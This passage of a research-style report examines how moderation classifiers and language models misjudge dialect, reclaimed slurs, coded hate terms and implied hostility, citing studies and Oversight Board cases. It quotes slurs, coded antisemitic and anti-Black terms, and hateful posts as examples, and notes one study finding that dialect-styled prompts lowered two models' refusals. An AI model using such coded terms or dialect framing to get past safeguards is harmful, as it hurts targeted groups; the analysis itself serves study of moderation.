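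The main weakness is that a language model wrote the dialect and no native speakers checked it. In one example, the standard prompt describes a boy doing a "dynamic jump trick" on a skateboard. The AAE version has him "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rises from 0.05 to 0.92. The rise may be due to "sick" or "and stuff", neither of which is specific to AAE. The prompts also concern images rather than insults between people, so the rates may not apply to social media posts.

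Kim and colleagues ran a smaller check of OpenAI's service in German and Arabic. The service detected 31.9 per cent of harmful prompts in standard German and 24.1 per cent in Bavarian. Detection fell from 27.7 per cent in Modern Standard Arabic to 25.2 per cent in Egyptian Arabic. The service did not flag significantly more harmless prompts in either dialect than in the standard variety.

### Language models as judges of toxicity

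Platforms can also ask a general language model how toxic a text is. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested whether the rating changes with the dialect. They took English statements that people had rated for toxicity and used software to convert them into ten varieties of English. They also used machine translation to produce versions in other languages and dialects, for 60 varieties in total. Three small language models then rated every version from 1 to 5. The table shows how often two of the models agreed with the human ratings after the researchers grouped the scores into three levels.

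| Variety | Mistral-NeMo | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 63.5% | 61.2% |
| AAE | 59.4% | 57.1% |
| Indian English | 58.9% | 57.9% |
| Nigerian English | 60.3% | 59.8% |
| Singapore English | 58.3% | 59.1% |
| Standard Arabic | 57.8% | 51.7% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 54.5% | 51.1% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 51.4% | 49.4% |
| South Levantine Arabic | 53.3% | 52.9% |

Both models did best on standard English, but they scored only one to five points lower on other varieties of English. A bigger problem was that they agreed poorly with people, even on standard English. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so we can infer little from these figures about the models a platform would use today.

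Faisal and colleagues summarised the results in a consistency score, which is 100 per cent minus the average gap in accuracy between a standard variety and its dialects. The three models averaged 96.2 per cent. However, a model can be equally accurate on two varieties and still make different kinds of errors. Suppose a model judges 100 harmless and 100 harmful posts in each variety. In standard English, it flags 10 of the harmless posts and misses 30 of the harmful ones. In AAE, it flags 30 harmless posts and misses 10 harmful ones. Its accuracy is 80 per cent in both, so its consistency score is 100 per cent, but it wrongly flags three times as many posts in AAE.

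Evidence from related tasks also suggests that newer models react to dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's possible replies during training. These were about 4 per cent less accurate at predicting people's preferences in AAE, and they often ranked AAE text below its equivalent in mainstream white English. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined software that detects emotions in text. One model's false-positive rate for anger was 25 per cent for texts with few AAE features and 60 per cent for texts with many. The best models wrongly detected anger more often in AAE, but joy less often. Dialect can also make models less cautious. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models refused requests less often when the instructions imitated AAE or Singapore English.

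Guard models have been tested less in this way. *TWGuard* (2026) found existing multilingual guard models inadequate for local usage in Taiwan and trained one specifically for it. None of these studies tests regional varieties of Spanish, such as the Uruguayan Spanish in which Cavani thanked a friend. The Nigerian English results all come from text that rule-based software converted.

### Running the test

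A builder can avoid most of the weaknesses above by combining natural posts with matched versions of them.

1. Collect natural text from people who say that they speak the dialect and who agree to its use. Draw it at random from ordinary conversation, because a search for swear words or insults will produce an unusual sample. Collect posts in the standard variety in the same way, on similar topics. A dialect-detection program can help to find candidates, but speakers should confirm them.

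2. Ask several speakers of the dialect to label each post under the platform's written rule, and keep every answer. The sample should include harmful posts in the dialect too. Harris and colleagues point out that false alarms about AAE can obscure real abuse within Black communities, such as harassment of Black women or Black LGBT people.

3. Have speakers write a standard version of each dialect post, changing as little as possible. "She at the library studying" becomes "She is at the library studying", a pair that Ghimire uses. Other speakers should check that the two versions mean the same and sound natural. Add a third version with random typing errors as a control.

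4. Compare the errors at the threshold that the platform actually uses. Start with the natural posts, which show how often each group's harmless speech gets a flag in practice. Then compare the matched versions, which show how much of the difference is due to wording. Do the same for missed harm, because, as Sabadin and colleagues found, the language that a system reads worst can look the best treated if only false positives count.

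5. Find the words responsible. Take the harmless posts that the system flags only in dialect and change one feature at a time, such as a swear word, a spelling or a verb form, until the flag disappears. Then try the suspected word in new harmless sentences to confirm that it has the same effect there.

Suppose the system judges 1,000 harmless pairs in the matched comparison from the fourth step. It flags both versions of 20 pairs, only the AAE version of 60, and only the standard version of 15. The false-positive rates are 8.0 per cent for AAE and 3.5 per cent for standard English. The evidence that dialect matters comes from the 75 pairs in which only one version was flagged. If dialect made no difference, those pairs would split roughly evenly, and a split of 60 to 15 would almost never happen by chance. With only 100 pairs and the same rates, the verdicts would differ in about seven or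 eight pairs, too few to rule out chance.

The fifth step shows the builder what to fix. If replacing "his ass" with "him" clears 40 of those 60 posts, the system has mainly failed to learn one harmless construction, and the builder knows which examples to add when retraining it. If no single change clears many posts, the system is probably reacting to several features of the dialect together, and a list of exceptions for individual words won't help much.

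## Telling reclaimed slurs from abuse

A sentence containing a reclaimed slur can be a joke from one person and abuse from another. A builder therefore can't correct wrong flags by finding the word responsible and teaching the classifier to accept it, as they can with harmless posts in dialect. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) quotes a tweet by someone who had been to drag events on six of the previous seven days: "none of you cross dressers talk to me I need a BREAK". Friends from the drag scene would take this as affectionate complaining, but it would sound like contempt from a stranger in the street.

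A guard model usually receives only the text, which may not show who is speaking, who is listening or how they know each other.

### Five posts that Meta restored

In June 2026, the Oversight Board published its decision on the Udaiya Chamar video, the "my cholo" comment and three other posts that Meta had removed for containing slurs. Users posted all five on Facebook or Instagram between April and November 2025, and Meta admitted its mistake in each case.

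| Language | What the user posted | Why Meta restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | A podcast clip in which a drag queen describes their own walk and clothes using "Πούστης", a slur for gay men | The speaker used the slur for themselves |
| Turkish | A video in which the user, filming in a Berlin street, calls themselves "ibne", also a slur for gay men | The speaker used the slur for themselves |
| Spanish | A comment calling a friend "my cholo" | Ecuadorians often use the word with affection |
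| English | A rap battle in which a white rapper repeats a Black rapper's verse with "cracker" in place of the n-word | The performers used first-person phrases such as "one of my crackers" |
| Hindi | A video about the revolutionary Udaiya Chamar | The caption showed that the user wanted to raise awareness of Dalit history |

Meta got the Greek and Turkish speakers' cases wrong, even though they were easy. Its exception for people who use slurs about themselves applies only if their intention is clear, and it is hard to see how these speakers could have made theirs clearer. The Turkish speaker even joked about shocking other Turks in Berlin by speaking the language there.

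The Ecuadorian comment is harder to judge, because nothing in it shows whether the writer belongs to the group that "cholo" targets. Meta relied on how Ecuadorians commonly use the word. The writer said it was "a simple greeting of affection for a friend", but only in the appeal.

Four of the five posts were in languages other than English, and the Board is particularly worried about mistakes in those languages. But five selected appeals cannot show how often Meta makes such mistakes, or whether it makes more in Greek than in English. They also provide no evidence about abuse that Meta left up after mistaking it for reclamation.

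### When reviewers see only part of a post

Another Board case, published in April 2026, involved a Brazilian user's Instagram post of nine images honouring older lesbians, whose relationships people used to dismiss as "very close friendships". Two images contained "sapatão", a Brazilian slur for lesbians. According to the magazine Out, one of the two read "Toda sapatão é uma potência", roughly "Every lesbian is powerful".

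Meta removed a different image, which didn't contain the word. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* records that the user appealed, arguing that lesbians like her use the word to strip it of its negative meaning. Meta restored the image because it contained no slur, and added that the carousel as a whole used the word positively.

The Oversight Board's earlier case *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* involved the opposite mistake. The poem was spread over a carousel of images, but moderators assessed only the one that contained slurs because their review system did not show them the rest.

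Showing reviewers the whole post helps only if they take all of it into account. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer life in Arabic culture posted pictures of words that people use against "effeminate" men, including "zamel" and "foufou". The caption, in Arabic and English, explained that the aim was "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Meta removed the post, restored it when the user appealed, removed it again when someone else reported it, and restored it after an internal review. Three moderators had decided it broke the rules. The Oversight Board thought the caption should have alerted them that an exception might apply.

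### Friendly insults and ordinary slang

Members of some groups also insult each other affectionately without using slurs. Linguists call this mock impoliteness. Drag queens have a form of it called "reading", in which they pick out one another's flaws. *The use of ‘reading’ as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness* reports that drag queens value reading because it helps them develop "a thick skin" against a hostile world.

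*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) examined how toxicity software scores such talk. According to Dorn and colleagues, an algorithm that moderates comments at the New York Times rated tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. Over-flagging and missed harm may both have contributed, since joking insults raise the drag queens' scores and white nationalists can lower theirs by writing politely. An algorithm designed to detect rudeness could rank the two groups this way and be working as intended, but it would be a poor tool for finding hate.

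To measure over-flagging directly, researchers need posts that people have judged harmless. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,405 such examples of English queer slang, covering more than 500 terms, from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles. The researchers labelled the examples themselves, and 33 volunteers, most of whom had not worked on the project, checked about an eighth of them.

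The team then ran two small classifiers on the harmless examples, with a threshold of 0.5. One flagged 7.81 per cent of them and the other 31.16 per cent. The classifiers scored reclaimed slurs highest, but also gave high scores to some phrases without slurs, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family". Many of these phrases come from Black and Latino drag communities. The collection has no harmful examples, so it cannot show whether the classifier with fewer false alarms is better or just misses more abuse.

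Even people who know the slang often cannot tell whether a writer belongs to the group concerned. Volunteers and the lead researcher agreed fairly well on whether a sentence was harmful, but much less on whether its author was a member of the group, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

### The same words from an insider and an outsider

Dorn and colleagues tested how much the author's identity matters. They started with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and picked out those that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic but that seemed to use a slur harmlessly. They turned these into 109 templates with a gap where the slur had been, and filled each gap with eight different slurs in turn. Six transgender or non-binary annotators shared the work of judging the resulting texts, rating each one both as if its author belonged to the group the slur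 targets and as if the author did not.

The annotators labelled 15.5 per cent of the texts harmful if an insider had written them and 82.4 per cent if an outsider had. Part of this gap comes from the definition of harm they were given. Using a slur pejoratively, attacking a minority or spreading a negative stereotype counted as harmful only if an outsider did it. An insider's text counted as harmful only if it gave someone reasonable fear of injury or defended an oppressive system.

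The researchers then tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones. They reported the results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the system flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

No system had an F1 score above 0.24 on the 464 texts that clearly came from an insider, for example because the writer said "some of us". F1 is not accuracy, and it tends to be low when harmful texts are rare. The published recall figures imply that only 15 of the 464 texts were harmful. *Flagged for Being Queer* (Cohen, 2024) therefore misreads the scores when it says that the models were in some cases right less than 24 per cent of the time.

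From the same figures, we estimate that GPT-3.5, with no information about the author, flagged about 60 per cent of the harmless texts while catching 14 of the 15 harmful ones. Mistral, also without that information, flagged about 28 per cent of the harmless texts. When told that an insider had written the text and given four worked examples, Mistral flagged only about 5 per cent of the harmless texts but missed 10 of the 15 harmful ones, up from four. With that prompt it had the top F1 score, 0.24, so a model can have a very low F1 and still raise few false alarms.

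These rates would not apply to ordinary queer speech, because the researchers chose tweets that a classifier had already misjudged. The comparison between slurs applies more widely. The three language models' scores depended on the particular slur much more than the annotators' labels did. Without information about the author, the choice of slur explained at least 19 per cent of the variation in the models' scores, but no more than 5 per cent of the variation in the annotators' labels.

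### How nine systems judged 300 posts

Chance and Chang ran a broader audit on the 300 IYKYK posts, which contain the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. They tested four moderation systems (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation service) and four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model they call WildChat), with Perspective for comparison.

Chance and Chang counted a post as reclaimed if most of IYKYK's annotators saw either pride or insular reclamation in it, and as derogatory otherwise. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed. The general models had to choose between the same two labels. For systems that only flag content, a flag counted as "derogatory".

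The audit measured agreement between each system and the annotators' majority using Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a model labels half the posts as reclaimed. If it chose them at random, it would agree with the annotators on 50 per cent of posts. If it agrees on 65 per cent, kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.30. If it agrees on 45 per cent, kappa is −0.10.

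Those two values are the lowest and highest that Chance and Chang found across all three slurs. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, every system did worse than chance except Llama 3.1, which reached only 0.04. The models' explanations for labeling a use of the n-word as reclaimed referred vaguely to "communities" and "empowerment" and rarely mentioned Black people unless the prompt had drawn attention to the group. The audit does not establish why the n-word was hardest.

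Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it is based on, while Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 were almost equal. WildGuard did worst, flagging every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so its verdicts were almost no help in telling the two apart.

These results are limited evidence about the systems that platforms use now. The general models date from 2024 or earlier, and WildGuard was designed to judge prompts to an assistant and its replies, not social media posts. The labels are also unreliable, since IYKYK's annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance about the kind of reclamation. Chance and Chang don't report how well a single annotator would agree with the majority of the others, so we can't tell how much of the low agreement between models and labels is due to the models'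 errors.

The annotators also had to assume that each author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not mention this to the models. A model that labelled a post derogatory because it treated its author as an outsider would have been marked wrong, even if the annotators would have given an outsider's post the same label.

### What a definition in the prompt changes

Chance and Chang also tried a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". This improved F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. The prompt also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group, so some of the improvement may have come from that instruction rather than the definitions. OpenAI's moderation service improved too, but its result is hard to interpret because the paper describes the service both as returning scores and as writing explanations.

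The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations, which began to repeat the prompt's wording whichever label the models chose. "Reclamatory", which appears only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

ShieldGemma cannot write explanations, so the researchers added a sentence to its hate-speech policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. F1 measures how well a system identifies reclaimed posts, but a system can raise it by flagging less. A system that flagged nothing would treat every post as reclaimed and be right about 59 per cent of them, for an F1 of 0.74.

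The added sentence lowered ShieldGemma's estimate of the probability of a violation for both reclaimed and derogatory posts, by an average of 0.13 and 0.06 respectively. For the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the b-word, the estimate fell more for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones. A platform could have got a similar result by raising the threshold for flagging posts.

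Changing the prompt could not help WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 even this much, because it does not affect their output. An operator who finds that either system suppresses reclaimed speech would have to retrain or replace it.

The audit tested only one set of definitions. Worked examples might help more. They reduced false alarms in the older models that Dorn and colleagues tested, although those models had also received the author's identity.

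### Whether profiles help

If identity matters so much, a system might do better by reading the author's profile. The MultiPRIDE competition tested this in early 2026. Nineteen teams built systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms in 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*). Five annotators labelled each post, and the majority decided the label. The systems saw only the post in one part of the competition, but could also see the author's short biography in the other, which covered Italian and Spanish.

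The organisers scored each system by averaging its F1 for reclaimed posts and its F1 for all other posts.

| Language | Agreement between annotators (alpha) | Best score from the post alone | Best score with the biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| English | 0.16 | 0.64 | Not tested |

Of the 24 systems that Ferrando and colleagues could compare with and without biographies, including their own baselines, 15 did worse with biographies. The researchers had expected them to help. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. Some teams blamed biographies that contained only "Music lover" or "Madrid". One Spanish speaker tweeted about waking up "más marica" than ever, applying a slur for gay men to themselves, but their profile mentioned only architecture and a Colombian city.

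The high Italian scores are also partly due to spelling. Three altered forms of the slur "frocio", such as "forcio", appeared 61 times in the test posts, always in reclaimed uses. "Trans", which is not usually a slur, appeared 456 times and was reclaimed in only five of them. A system could score well by memorising these patterns, but might then fail on posts where they don't hold. The organisers also chose posts by searching for words such as "pride" and "rainbow", so they probably found more open declarations than casual talk between friends.

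Errors differed between languages. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), by one of the teams, reports that its system struggled with irony and hypothetical remarks in English. In Italian, it mostly missed reclaimed uses, including casual ones such as "sono pure ricchione", in which the writer uses a slur for gay men to describe himself.

### Inferring who belongs to the group

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) went further in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* by trying to infer whether each tweet's author was LGBTQ+. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 guess from the tweet and the user's biography, and it classified about 40 per cent of users as LGBTQ+. They then trained a second model to reproduce those guesses and combined it with a model for detecting reclaimed slurs.

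The combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler model that used the same tweets and biographies without predicting anyone's identity. Neither difference was statistically significant. Each comparison used fewer than 170 posts, of which perhaps 20 to 30 contained reclaimed slurs, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit from predicting identity.

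The system wrongly classified some openly hostile tweets as reclaimed uses. One, in Italian, called gay people slurs and hoped the coronavirus would clean them up. Another promised to stop using such slurs once gay people learned to respect others' rights. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that the system's guess about the writer's identity may have outweighed the hostility of the text, though they couldn't confirm this.

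Even a fairly accurate guess about who belongs to the group a slur targets would misjudge many people. Suppose 1,000 people use a slur, 300 of them belong to the group, and software classifies 80 per cent of both members and non-members correctly. It would treat 60 members as outsiders and might delete their posts, while treating 140 outsiders as members and possibly excusing their abuse. The members it misses would probably include many people who keep their identity out of their profiles, some for their own safety.

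Privacy is the more serious objection. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge privacy and consent problems, and say that they used the guesses only to train their model and did not intend to establish anyone's identity. Yet they prompted DeepSeek to decide whether the user belonged to the LGBT community. A platform that did this at scale would create records of its users' presumed sexuality. If those records leaked, or a government demanded them, they could expose people to danger in countries that punish homosexuality, whether the guesses were right or wrong.

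Abusers could also exploit the system. The sample biography in Tedeschini and Fasulo's prompt includes "pansexual", a pair of pronouns and a rainbow flag. Anyone can add these to a profile in a minute, and abusers would have a reason to if it got them more lenient treatment.

Members of a group can also use slurs for that group to demean one another, and about a quarter of the answers in IYKYK favoured reporting posts with the n-word even when the author was assumed to be Black. These objections are strong enough that platforms should not infer authors' identities for moderation, especially since the experiments found so little benefit.

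### Using what the writer has chosen to reveal

A system can still use clues to identity that people volunteer in the post itself, such as "some of us" or "as a lesbian", though people can fake these too. The system should receive the caption, every image in a carousel and the earlier messages. It shouldn't search a user's history for signs of sexuality or race.

How the writer uses the word also helps to distinguish reclaimed slurs from abuse. In Dorn and colleagues' test, insiders' texts were more likely to be harmful when they applied the slur to someone else or to a group. None of the insiders' texts recalling someone's past use of a slur counted as harmful. Outsiders' texts were less likely to be harmful when they quoted a slur, discussed it or objected to someone else's use of it. A system can often recognise these uses without knowing who wrote the post.

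A builder can check whether a model uses such evidence by giving it each test post in three versions: the text alone, the text with a note that an insider wrote it, and the text with a note that an outsider did. Annotators from the targeted group should also judge the two versions with notes. If they would remove 20 per cent of the posts attributed to insiders and 60 per cent of those attributed to outsiders, a model that removes 60 per cent in all three versions is not using the notes. A model that matches both of the annotators' rates may be using the notes well, but the builder must also check that it removes the same posts as they would.

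The version with no note shows what kind of author the model assumes by default. If the model removes nearly 60 per cent of those posts, it is treating unidentified writers as outsiders, and most of the posts it wrongly removes will be from people who use the word among friends. The platform should choose that default deliberately for each word and market.

Some posts will still be impossible to judge from the available evidence. Chance and Chang recommend that human reviewers, not software, decide cases that depend on the speaker's identity. The Arabic case shows that those reviewers need to read the caption and know the exceptions.

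## Finding the abuse that familiar words do not reveal

If software chooses which posts human reviewers see by looking for familiar signs of abuse, hateful posts without those signs stay up and nobody examines them. This error is harder to notice than over-flagging, because a user whose harmless post is removed can appeal, while missing a hateful post creates no case for the platform to review.

### Local slurs and mixed languages

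"Amakwerekwere" is a South African slur for migrants from elsewhere in Africa. A Zulu tweet uses it while warning dark-skinned people who like foreign films to stay away from eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) prints the tweet with an English translation that turns the slur into "foreigner". A moderator or classifier working from that translation would miss the slur.

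Another tweet in their collection starts in English with "he said" and continues in Twi, a Ghanaian language, calling a political party's Ewe members animals. A program that treats the tweet as English will recognize only two harmless words and the party's initials. Changing the script causes a similar problem. The word list that Sabadin and colleagues tested matched nothing in Hindi written in Latin letters.

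AfriHate covers tweets from 2012 to 2023 in fifteen African languages. To find tweets to label, Muhammad and colleagues asked native speakers for hateful, abusive or controversial keywords. Social media influencers also asked their followers to suggest words through an anonymous form. Trained native speakers then labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and recorded which characteristic, such as ethnicity or religion, each hateful tweet attacked. Existing programs for identifying a tweet's language often failed because people mixed languages and scripts, so the researchers built their own.

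Some of the keywords were misleading. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, and most of the Hausa tweets in a first sample were neutral.

The table shows how well two systems identified hateful tweets. The first is a model trained on AfriHate tweets in all fifteen languages, and the second is GPT-4o with 20 labelled examples in its prompt. The figures are F1 scores for the "hateful" label, where 1 is perfect.

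| Language | Trained model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Algerian Arabic | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Amharic | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Hausa | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Igbo | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Oromo | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Somali | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Swahili | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Tigrinya | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Twi | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Xhosa | 0.72 | 0.38 |
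| Yorùbá | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Zulu | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The trained model did better than GPT-4o in ten languages, although it is far smaller. It did very badly in Yorùbá, where it had few hateful examples to learn from. A platform that tested the model only in Swahili and Igbo would not find out how weak it was in Somali.

These scores don't translate directly into miss rates. A hateful tweet that a system labelled "abusive" counts as an error here, though a platform that acts on both labels would have caught it. Annotator agreement also varied by language, from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. More importantly, the researchers found most of the tweets by searching for words that somebody already knew. Slurs that nobody suggested are probably rare in the data, so real systems may miss more than the scores indicate. Muhammad and colleagues also warn against using models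 built on AfriHate to remove posts automatically, because the risk of false positives is high.

### Test cases for four Southeast Asian languages

Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, took a more controlled approach for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They adapted 655 sentence templates from HateCheck into each language. Language models wrote the first drafts and native speakers corrected them. Local experts chose which groups to include, guided by each country's laws, and supplied 10 to 15 common slurs per language. Three native speakers then checked each of 16,415 sentences. The researchers kept the 13,579 for which all three agreed with the intended label and found no problem with the wording.

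They also had a language model write a second, more colloquial set. The table shows the F1 scores of three general models on the first set, and of the best one, OpenAI's o3, on the second.

| Language | o3 | Gemini | DeepSeek | o3, colloquial set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Tagalog | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Thai | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vietnamese | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

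Tagalog was the hardest language in the colloquial set, but o3 and Gemini did worst in Thai on the checked sentences. Some of the drop between the two sets may come from poor test sentences. People checked only 400 of the 19,802 colloquial sentences, and 72 per cent of those passed.

Most models recognised open threats and common slurs. They did much worse on implied insults, and they often flagged people who quoted hate speech to condemn it. On the colloquial set, F1 was between 0.70 and 0.78 when the target was religion or ethnicity, but often below 0.60 when it was disability or people living with HIV.

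SEAHateCheck doesn't test how models handle rare slurs, because the experts supplied common ones. It also has no tests of deliberate language mixing, which Ng and colleagues say people in the region often use to avoid detection.

### Ordinary words with a hostile meaning

A moderation system can miss abuse when a familiar word takes on a different meaning in a hostile post. On Chinese social media, "安卓" ("Android") can describe a person as low-class, in contrast to people who own Apple phones, and "田园女" ("country girl") can be a label for feminists. According to CyberWell's *Policy Recommendations Regarding Meta Oversight Board Cases Involving Coded Language*, people writing in English and Arabic use "juice" and "tiny hat" to refer to Jews. Adding any of these words to a slur list would cause many false alarms.

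Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, collected 974 such Chinese terms and tested whether systems could recognise them in sentences. The test had 490 sentences that used a new term harmfully and 134 that used one harmlessly. Baidu's moderation service caught none of the harmful sentences, Perspective caught 5.9 per cent, and the best of the five commercial services, from Alibaba Cloud, caught 26.3 per cent. GPT-4o caught 55.8 per cent and the newer Gemini 3 Flash caught 91.8 per cent. The published figures imply that Gemini wrongly flagged only about 4 of the harmless sentences.

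The researchers also trained a small model to look up unfamiliar terms on the web before deciding whether a sentence was harmful. It caught 92.9 per cent of the harmful sentences, compared with 62.1 per cent for the same model without the training or the search. This is a promising way to keep up with slang without constant retraining, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from searching and how much from training on similar sentences. A language model wrote many of the examples, so real posts may be harder. Searching also helps only once somebody has explained the term online. Cui and colleagues counted a hostile meaning as established only if it appeared on the first page of search results, which excludes the newest terms.

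Models do less well on real posts. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky, of which 44.8 per cent contained coded language. The models correctly classified 79 to 82 per cent of posts as containing coded language or not, but located only 48 to 62 per cent of the coded expressions. A prompt describing the kinds of coded language raised this to between 59 and 66 per cent. The posts covered all kinds of sensitive topics, including sex and drugs, so these figures don't measure how often models miss hate speech in particular. They suggest, though, that a builder shouldn't rely on a model alone to compile a list of new terms.

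Showing a model how a community uses a word helps it explain the word much more accurately. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the white supremacist forum Stormfront and the misogynist forum Incels in *IYKYK*, a different project from the reclaimed-slur dataset of the same name. In one post, the model Llama 3.3 interpreted "going ER" as extreme emotional distress. On Incels, the phrase refers to the killer Elliot Rodger and means committing a mass murder of women. Experts judged 44.7 per cent of the model's explanations of Incels terms correct when it had only the word and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3 per cent when it had full instructions and ten example posts.

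When the task was to decide whether a word was in-group language at all, examples helped most models recognise more of the real terms but also led them to wrongly select more ordinary words. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may need less help.

### Two posts with monkey emoji

Emoji cause the same difficulty as ordinary words, because most uses are harmless. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts from May 2025 that Meta left up. In Brazil, a Facebook user posted a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video named the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and referred to boys rising in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji. In Ireland, an Instagram user replied to a video condemning racist abuse of a Black woman. The user looked forward to "glorious fun" with all the monkeys out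 in the street, using emoji in place of the word "monkeys".

Meta's rules explicitly prohibit comparing Black people to apes, in words or pictures, and its instructions to moderators mention the monkey emoji, but Meta failed to apply the rule. Its software flagged both posts as possible violations, then classified the Brazilian one as acceptable. It took no action on the Irish comment because it couldn't confidently identify the language, which was English.

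Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but Meta did not prioritize either for human review. When the people who reported them appealed, human reviewers left both up. A routing fault had sent the Brazilian post to someone who didn't know Portuguese. Meta removed both in July 2025, after the Board selected the cases.

Banning the emoji would not have been sensible. The Board looked at the 150 public posts with the monkey emoji that drew the most engagement over a year, and most were animal videos, memes or pranks. In discussions of Black people, some people used it to dehumanise them, others to describe racism they had experienced, and others apparently to joke about themselves. The Board therefore told Meta to audit its training data and keep adding recent examples of emoji in every language. It also asked for active monitoring before, during and after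 major sporting events.

Meta told the Board that it now uses large language models to recheck posts, mainly those already flagged for removal. That can prevent wrongful removals, but it won't find hateful posts that the first system missed.

### Hostility without any marked word

Some hateful posts contain no slur, code word or threat. A writer might claim that groups which increase crime harm a community, and that a certain minority has increased crime in the town. Readers can infer that the writer wants the minority gone. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) calls this soft hate speech and tests twelve systems on 4,745 examples aimed at 28 groups.

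On average, the systems detected 76.8 per cent of the original, openly hateful posts, but only 43.5 per cent of the soft versions. The rate fell from 91.6 to 70.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini, from 71.2 to 16.5 per cent for the smallest version of Llama Guard 3, and from 68.9 to 12.3 per cent for HateRoBERTa, an older classifier.

Su and colleagues did not measure false positives, so a system that flagged every political argument would have scored 100 per cent. Their annotators found a hostile position in only 85 per cent of a sample of the soft examples, so some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable judgments. Whether a platform should remove the hostile examples depends on its rules. A rule against slurs and threats permits most of them, and a rule broad enough to prohibit them could also prohibit ordinary disputes about immigration or crime.

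In another experiment, the researchers added the unstated premise to each text, such as the claim that the group harms the community. One small model's detection rate on the most indirect examples rose from 23.0 to 92.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that models recognise explicit hostility but fail to infer it when it is implied. The result fits that explanation, but adding the premise also made the task easier because the text became openly hostile.

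### What five commercial services flagged and missed

Many websites buy moderation services from technology companies. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five of these services between March and August 2024, sending them more than five million queries. The table compares results on two of their four English datasets. The first contains comments from news sites, where the hate is mostly explicit. The second focuses on implied stereotypes.

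| Service | Explicit: harmless flagged | Explicit: hateful missed | Implied: harmless flagged | Implied: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more of the implied hate. Google's missed the least on both sets, but only because it flagged at least half of the harmless text. On ToxiGen, a dataset of largely machine-written text, it flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flagged sentences were harmless.

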